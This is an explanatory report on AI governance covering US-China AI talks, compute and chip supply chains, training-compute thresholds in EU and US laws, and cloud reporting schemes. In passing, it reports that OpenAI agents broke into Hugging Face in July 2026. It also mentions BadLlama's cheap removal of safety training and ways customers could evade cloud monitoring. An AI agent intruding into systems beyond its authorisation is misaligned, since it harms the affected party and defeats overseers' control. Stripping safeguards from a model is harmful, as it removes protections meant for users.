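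Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

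Because time was short, the US and Chinese governments planned to take up specific issues in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for that round. The two sides would first define a serious risk and a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how soon, and what to disclose. Finally, they would decide what should happen if one side failed to do so, which would make reporting more like an obligation than a courtesy.

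*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

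The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean that a person chooses each target or only that a person approves a list of targets without time to read it.

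None of these agreements restricts what a developer may train or release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write those requirements into its own law without a treaty, although each would want to know that the other was enforcing them.

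### Why the leading states resist binding terms

The US and China each hope that advanced AI will bring economic and military advantages, and fear that the other will get them first. The US has another reason to avoid a treaty. Most leading developers are American, so it can regulate them under its own law whenever it chooses, as Chatham House points out. A treaty would limit that freedom in exchange for limits on China that the US might not be able to verify.

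Secrecy makes compliance with a treaty difficult to check. An inspector might need to see how a developer trained a model or examine its parameters, or weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Chatham House concludes that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders this access. American developers would presumably object for the same reason, particularly if the inspectors included Chinese officials.

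A simple model shows how much depends on checking. Suppose both countries consider a limit on dangerous training runs. Let G be what a country gains if both comply, and L what it loses if it complies while the other secretly cheats. Let p be the chance that the other complies, and d the chance of catching a cheat early enough to withdraw without loss. If a race with no limits counts as zero, joining is worthwhile when

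p × G > (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Suppose a country thinks that falling behind would be nine times as bad as mutual restraint would be good. If it has no means of checking for cheating (d = 0), it should join a treaty only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will comply. That threshold falls to 82% if inspectors would catch half of all cheating in time, and to 47% if they would catch 90%. Weak checks therefore make little difference to rivals who distrust each other, but strong checks could make a treaty possible. Strong checks would also discourage cheating, which the model leaves out.

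But inspections strict enough to catch most cheating may expose the secrets each side wants to protect. Proposals to monitor chips instead of models are partly an attempt to get around this. The incident channel avoids the problem because it requires very little of either side. Neither gives up a capability, so neither loses much if the other stays silent. That probably explains why the two governments could agree on it within days, but it also limits what the channel can achieve.

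Chatham House expects durable international rules to emerge only after a crisis, when the harm from inaction outweighs the burden of coordinating. The hacking incidents of July 2026 were a mild test of this. Two months later the US and China had agreed on no limits, but they had a dialogue and a plan for an alert channel, which is more than the "standstill" Chatham House described. A worse incident might lead to more agreement, but it might also make each government more anxious to stay ahead, especially if it blamed the other.

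### Law-making capacity or different aims?

One way to separate the two is to ask what would change if a government could pass any law it wanted tomorrow. Very little would change in Britain, because the government already has a large majority and has not decided that it wants a law on frontier models. Parliament can also act quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. Japan's lack of penalties also reflects a choice, since its parliament passed the law within a few months and could have included fines.

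The difficulties in passing China's general law and Brazil's bill look more like problems of capacity. Officials or legislators in both countries have said they want a broad law but have had trouble settling its contents. South Korea had the capacity to pass a law but not to apply it at once, so its grace period gives companies and regulators time to prepare. But the small fines were a choice, because the legislature could have set larger ones from the start.

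In every country, the content of the rules depends more on the government's aims than on its capacity. China's first concern is public opinion, the EU's is product safety and fundamental rights, and Japan's is the growth of its industry. Better-staffed legislatures would pass these laws sooner, but the laws would still differ. The US and China share at least one aim, since both say that humans should stay in control of AI, but a treaty is difficult because neither can confirm that the other is acting on that aim.

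## What makes chips easier to govern than software or data?

Unlike a model's weights, which a thief can copy, each additional chip has to be manufactured. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware, builds on this difference. Its 19 authors included OpenAI staff and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

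The argument for governing compute assumes that compute matters for what AI can do and that governments can control it. The evidence offered for the first assumption is scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters. The curve predicts average error better than it predicts particular skills. A regulator who knows how much compute went into a model can therefore guess that the model is powerful, but not whether it can help design a virus.

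### The four properties

For the second point, Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that AI's other ingredients mostly lack.

**Detectability.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in large buildings that need power lines, cooling and planning permission, while an algorithm or a dataset fits on a few hard drives. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner uses it for, and most large data centres do mainly non-AI work. Electricity use doesn't settle the question either, because climate simulations can look much like AI training on a power meter, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari adds that nobody has published the rate of false alarms from this kind of monitoring.

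Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can disconnect a user, and while one customer is using it, another can't. Data and algorithms can be kept secret, but once published they are almost impossible to withdraw. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Published model weights are just as hard to withdraw because they are easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so it would fit on a portable drive.

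**Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. It is much harder to quantify a research team's talent or a dataset's quality. Sastry and colleagues also say that compute is easy to verify, but this is too optimistic for training runs. Ansari points out that the EU and the US have both relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that neither has an independent technical way to check them.

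**Supply chain concentration.** A few companies dominate each of the main steps in making AI chips, whereas anyone can collect text from the internet.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
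| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and "medium" seems too high for the excludability of a model whose weights are already public. Trained models score high on concentration because few companies can build the best ones. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already use this concentration by placing duties directly on those companies.

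### From lithography machines to cloud firms

The chip supply chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. One machine weighs about 165 tons, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Most of the AI chips made with these machines come from one customer, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026)). Those figures include chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is even higher, with nearly the whole global supply passing through it, according to Epoch AI's *What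 you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Three companies make most of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their rounded shares of second-quarter revenue at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. For a regulator, the order matters less than the number of suppliers, which is still only three.

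TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the global supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. AI chips are therefore easier to count at the memory and packaging stages than on the processor lines, which mostly make chips for other products. Limiting memory and packaging would also harm the phone industry less than limiting processor production.

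Most chip designers don't own factories. Nvidia's designs account for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, supplied about 6% of the chips in 2025.

The chain ends with the companies that buy the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. All five except Meta rent out compute on a large scale.

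Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute used by the frontier developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of the world's total. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, search features and other companies' models. A register of all AI chips would therefore record a lot of ordinary business along with frontier AI.

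Most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share depends on what is counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

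The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each disrupt the supply of new AI chips by blocking exports from companies on their territory. They would have little control over the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already bought by the end of 2025.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, in 90 days. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so its chips must together perform about 1.3 × 10^19 useful operations per second. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14, or 40% of its top speed. So:

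10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 chips

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power once servers and cooling are included (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*). The run would therefore need about 45 megawatts.

Chips from 2026 do more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, with the capacity of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. If that ratio holds in training and each chip draws about 1,000 watts, the numbers change as follows:

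| | H100 (2022) | Average Google chip shipped in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| Power for the data centre | 45 megawatts | 26 megawatts |

Even on the newer chips, the run needs as much electricity as about 20,000 American homes, and a dedicated building drawing that much power is hard to hide. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, better hardware alone would take almost ten years to bring the run below one megawatt. A developer willing to spread the work over nine months could get there sooner, because the run would already need only about 4,300 chips and 9 megawatts.

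So a training run of a fixed size becomes harder to spot each year, but the largest runs don't, because they have been growing faster than chips have improved. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 120,000 of the newer chips and 240 megawatts if it also took 90 days.

The bigger difficulty is that most developers wouldn't build a new data centre for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Over three months, such a run would use less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Satellite images can show the data centre, but not whether a job inside has crossed a legal threshold. The cloud company's records could show that, since it bills customers by the chip-hour.

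### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues suggest three ways for governments to use compute, though they disagree among themselves about which measures would be wise.

First, governments can use chips to see who is building what. Analysts already estimate this from company accounts and photographs of data centres. Governments could go further and require developers and cloud firms to report large training runs, or set up an international registry in which manufacturers and resellers record every transfer of an AI chip. A secret factory for unregistered chips would be a small worry, because factories that make competitive chips are so hard to build. Governments could also learn something about how a data centre uses its chips without reading anyone's data. For example, a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while a cluster that is training a model mostly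 works on data stored on site.

Governments could also influence who gets compute. Some already subsidize it for universities, and they could favour particular projects, such as public health research or defences against cyberattacks. A more drastic proposal is to slow AI development with a yearly quota on chip production, or with a "compute reserve" that buys most new chips and releases them gradually. For instance, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for six months. Either measure would probably make compute more expensive, and academics already struggle to afford it.

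Rival countries could pool their chips in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The more chips a country committed to the laboratory, the fewer it would have left for a secret project of similar size.

The third use is enforcement. A government could order cloud firms to cut off a developer that breaks the law, much as authorities shut down the servers of illegal websites. Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips themselves. One such limit would restrict how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could link thousands of them for a large training run. Another would let a large run start only after several parties had approved it. These limits would stay with a chip wherever its owner took it, but Sastry and colleagues call them highly speculative.

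Governments could use some of these proposals much sooner than others. Ansari rates cloud firms' existing metadata and billing records as usable today, while meters built into chips still need research. Seeing who uses compute is therefore the most realistic of the three uses in the near term, along with the simplest forms of subsidy.

### Why inference matters too

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI needs controls during training, although most lawmakers regulate products when companies sell or use them. They say a single copy of a finished model may run on only a few dozen chips, which a regulator would struggle to find. Thieves can also steal the weights, and they won't follow rules on use. Training is easier to watch because it needs far more compute in one place.

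Running many copies of an AI system at once takes more chips than running one. On 5 September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the famous Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. At the same speed, 100 agents would have taken about a year to produce that much text.

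Controls on inference compute could help governments limit the use of a model even after somebody has copied it. A thief with the weights and a few dozen chips could run some agents, but to run 10,000 the thief would have to rent or buy more compute from somebody. The controls can't prevent every use of a stolen model, but they can limit how much work it does.

The amount of compute was still small beside a training run. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took

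2 × 10^12 × 1.3 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one part in 3,600 of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. The agents also had to read files and each other's messages, but even ten times as much compute would be a tiny fraction of the training run. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million, an amount many companies could afford.

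Some important results need far less compute. Nearly 100 of the same agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. A regulator looking for large users of inference compute would probably miss a job of that size.

OpenAI did all of this with a model that was still in training and not on sale. Rules that begin when a company puts a model on the market would not have applied, and a training-compute threshold does not account for how many copies a developer runs. Sastry and colleagues had warned that a model could be dangerous while only its developer was using it, because the model might have easier access to private code and its own weights.

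Regulators may also need a different measure for inference. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in simple operations grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because agents depend more on memory and the connections between chips. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates how quickly companies are gaining the ability to do what OpenAI did in September.

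### Which causes of slow law this could ease

Each property of compute helps with some of the obstacles that have delayed binding AI rules.

| Cause of slow law | Property that could ease it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | Detectability: outsiders can find large data centres without the developer's help | What the models can do, and what agents do while they run |
| Difficulty of definition | Quantifiability: a law can name an amount of compute instead of defining "frontier AI" | The number goes out of date |
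| Fear of regulating first | Concentration: a developer that moves abroad still needs the same chips | Chip-making countries fear losing sales |
| Missing standards and staff | Concentration: there are few companies to inspect | Nobody has agreed on tests for a safe model |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Excludability: a government can withhold compute after harm appears | Harm is still hard to foresee, and shutting off a popular service is costly |
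| Pacing problem | None | New laws on compute need the same hearings and votes |
| Disagreement about aims | None | Governments and parties still want different rules |

Governing chips could help most by easing governments' fear of regulating first. If chipmakers sold only to buyers who accepted certain safety duties, a developer would gain nothing by moving to a country with weaker rules. But someone would have to make the chipmakers do this, and the four governments best placed to do so would face a version of the same problem, since each would be asking its own companies to turn away customers. They would also have to act while production is still concentrated, and Ansari argues that this period is getting shorter.

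Nothing about chips would have settled the dispute in Congress or led Britain to pass a law on frontier AI. Even complete records of OpenAI's chips in July 2026 would have shown only that hundreds of agents were running, not that they were breaking into Hugging Face.

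## How do compute thresholds and cloud reporting work, and what do they miss?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. Regulators use it to decide which models to examine first, but it doesn't establish that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter, to use alongside thresholds for capability (what a model can do) and risk (how likely and how bad the harm would be). For example, a law might require developers to test any model trained above a compute threshold. If a developer found that its model couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, that result would guide what the developer has to do next.

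### Thresholds in laws and bills

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. Above it, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions include a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

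American lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The California and New York laws, the Illinois bill and the June 2026 House draft all use it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule used it too.

| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Added test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (guideline only) | Produces text, speech, images or video | Document the model, respect copyright, summarize the training data | In force since August 2025 |
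| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | In force since August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training, security and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Weights not public | Get a licence to export the weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
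| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Take care to prevent mass harm; yearly audit | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (as rewritten) | 10^26 | Much the same | Much the same | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same | Much the same, plus outside audits | Awaiting signature in June 2026 |
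| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 (set by decree) | Further technical criteria | Assess and reduce risks | In force since January 2026, at first without fines |
| US House draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million for any duty, $500 million for the main ones | Safety framework, incident reports, audits every six months | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for the main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, audits | In committee in September 2026 |

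The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Lori Trahan's website, sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on each model it released and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. If it also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, it would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that the company followed it. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would also assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate.

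The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If a new method made dangerous models much cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The EU's scheme is more flexible. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new statute, and it can designate a model below that figure with similar capabilities or impact. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may know this before training begins, because companies plan large runs in advance.

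The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. Which models count as "most advanced" also changes over time, so a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should have a fair chance of exemption at the end of 2026, when the largest known training run is about 60 times bigger.

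### The case for thresholds and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute as the best first filter available. More capable models tend to use more compute, and a developer can estimate the amount before training, before anyone can test the model. It is a single number that an outsider could in principle check. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, and they don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

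Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Hooker gives the example of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

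Much of this disagreement depends on what the threshold triggers. Including a harmless model by mistake does little harm if the developer only has to send a notification, but it is a heavier burden if the developer must undergo an audit every six months. Leaving out a dangerous model is a problem in either case. On this point, Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to the American laws than to the EU's, because the American laws give no agency the power to designate a model below the threshold.

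### How many models cross the thresholds

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, about four known models had passed it, including GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out that another 22 had passed it. Where developers had published too little to estimate compute directly, Epoch inferred it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch puts at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, may therefore be below the threshold.

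| Threshold | Models known to exceed it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 by May 2025 | None |
| 10^25 | 33 by mid-2025, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | At least 4 with public estimates by late 2026 | About 30 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80); 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528) |

The forecast for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and those for 10^26 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI counted only notable models and counted a model and its later versions as one, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more models than Epoch AI forecast.

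The four models with public estimates above 10^26 are Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Many of the newest leading models have no public compute figure, so this count is weak evidence against a forecast of 30, and outsiders can't tell how many models SB 53 covers. An older forecast is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* projected that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in Epoch AI's data to do so was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

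If the EU's model-evaluation unit kept its 36 staff and every model in the forecast reached the European market, each person would be responsible for three to eight models by the end of 2028. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

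One solution is to tie the threshold to the largest run so far. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with over 200 above 10^26 in total. But a developer would have trouble knowing in advance whether its model was covered, since that would depend on what its rivals were training in secret. And a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. A moving threshold makes most sense if defences improve along with the models, or if the main worry is capabilities that nobody has seen before.

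### Why capability drifts away from counted compute

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pre-trained its V3 model on about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model, R1-Zero. This second stage took about 4% as much chip time as pre-training, and raised the model's score on an American mathematics contest for high-school students from 16% to over 70%. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but in this case it hardly changes the total, which stays at about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

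This problem may shrink as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. xAI indicated that it used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, which would roughly double the count. The EU's method also counts the compute used to generate private training data with a model. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

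Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to produce answers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^16 FLOP for an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found that on some tasks a hundredfold increase in inference compute could make up for roughly a tenfold cut in training compute. On such tasks, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 3 × 10^25, although the EU would presume systemic risk only for the second.

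**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters:

- Writing the tokens takes 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The small model's total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines leave out the compute that trained the stronger model, here 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Including that compute would put the small model well above the threshold.

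A small model distilled from a stronger one rarely learns everything the stronger one can do, so counting the compute used to train both would subject many weak models to the strictest duties. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

A developer that distils another company's model may also be unable to do the calculation above. It needs to know how many parameters the stronger model uses for each token, and most leading developers keep that secret.

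### The EU's rule for modified models

If a company modifies somebody else's model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission treats it as the developer of a new model. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so the threshold for Llama 3.1 405B would be 5.2 trillion tokens, about a third of the number used to train it. The company then has to document its own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the extra duties for such models.

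The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. It chose a fraction because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Companies that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, for very large models, this gives companies that know the original figure a much higher limit. A company that knew the original had used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, could use up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on changes before the rule applied, nearly a hundred times the limit for a company that didn't know.

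Small modifications can matter a great deal for safety. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's models, with 13 billion parameters, for less than $200. That buys roughly 10^20 FLOP, hundreds of times less than a cutoff of one third of the model's original training compute. Lowering the cutoff enough to cover such changes would not help much, because it would also cover thousands of companies that adapt models to write product descriptions or answer customers. Developers can address this risk better by keeping the weights secret, or by testing before release how easily someone could undo the safeguards.

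The American texts handle modification differently. SB 1047 set a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million for fine-tuning someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute from the original training run to that from later fine-tuning but sets no minimum for the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a small company that adapts an open model trained above 10^26 FLOP would count as a frontier developer. If it did, the revenue and spending tests would exempt it from the framework and audit requirements.

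### Other ways to decide whom to regulate

| What triggers the duties | When the developer knows | What it can cover that training compute misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | After at least part of the training | Small or distilled models with dangerous skills | Nobody has agreed on the tests, and a poor test can miss a skill |
| Spending on one model | Before training, roughly | Costly data and expert feedback | Prices change, and companies can assign costs to other projects |
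| Size of the company | Once a year | Experiments, unreleased models and internal use | A small company may build a dangerous model |

Capability is closest to what regulators care about. But a law that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would require every developer to test for them first, including developers whose models are almost certainly harmless. This is the main reason to keep compute, or something equally easy to measure, as the first step in deciding which models to regulate.

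*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks. It suggests covering companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. The paper argues that many of the risks come from how a company guards its weights, runs its experiments and uses its own models, which a rule based on a single model's training compute addresses poorly. Such a rule is also hard to apply when a developer keeps retraining and combining models, because it becomes unclear where one model ends and the next begins.

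The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because a rule for companies would have covered OpenAI even though the model was experimental and not yet on the market. The weakness of such a rule is that it can miss newcomers. If a team of 20 could distil a dangerous model for a few million dollars, neither a spending threshold of $1 billion nor a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover it.

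The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its heavier duties depend on a company's size and cover the models it uses internally. About every three months, large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. But the bill applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company could spend $10 billion on many smaller models and have no duties under it. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would also avoid the heavier duties because it would not meet the revenue test. The spending test includes security and evaluation costs, so a company just below its threshold could come under stricter rules by doing more safety work.

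### What a cloud company can see

All compute thresholds have so far relied on developers' own calculations of how much compute they used. But many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which have their own records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these companies keep records for regulators, check what large customers claim, and cut off customers that break the law. They model this on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are and report suspicious payments.

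A cloud company could do most of this without reading a customer's data or code:

1. It verifies who the customer is and who owns the company behind the account.
2. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time, which gives the most compute the customer could have used.
3. If that maximum is near a threshold, it checks whether the chips' network traffic looks like training or like serving customers.
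4. It asks the customer what the job is, compares the answer with its records, and reports to the regulator if the law requires it.

The second step eliminates nearly everyone. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most

10^4 × 10^15 × (2.6 × 10^6) = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

so it can't have reached 10^26 in that time. At a realistic 40% of top speed, the total would be about 10^25, right at the EU's threshold, and the company would have to look more closely. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour that is nearly $140 million, so the sales department would notice the customer long before any monitoring software did. The 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues also recommends leaving small-scale AI and other kinds of computing out of such controls, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes in a summary.

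The scheme has several gaps. A customer could split a training run among four cloud companies so that each saw only a quarter of it, and the full run could go unnoticed unless the companies shared records with a regulator. Shell companies and resellers can hide who the real customer is. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize than pre-training because much of it consists of generating text, which looks like ordinary inference.

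Developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, have no outside cloud company to report on them. Cloud companies may also compete with their customers. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic, and detailed records of Anthropic's training runs would be commercially valuable to Google.

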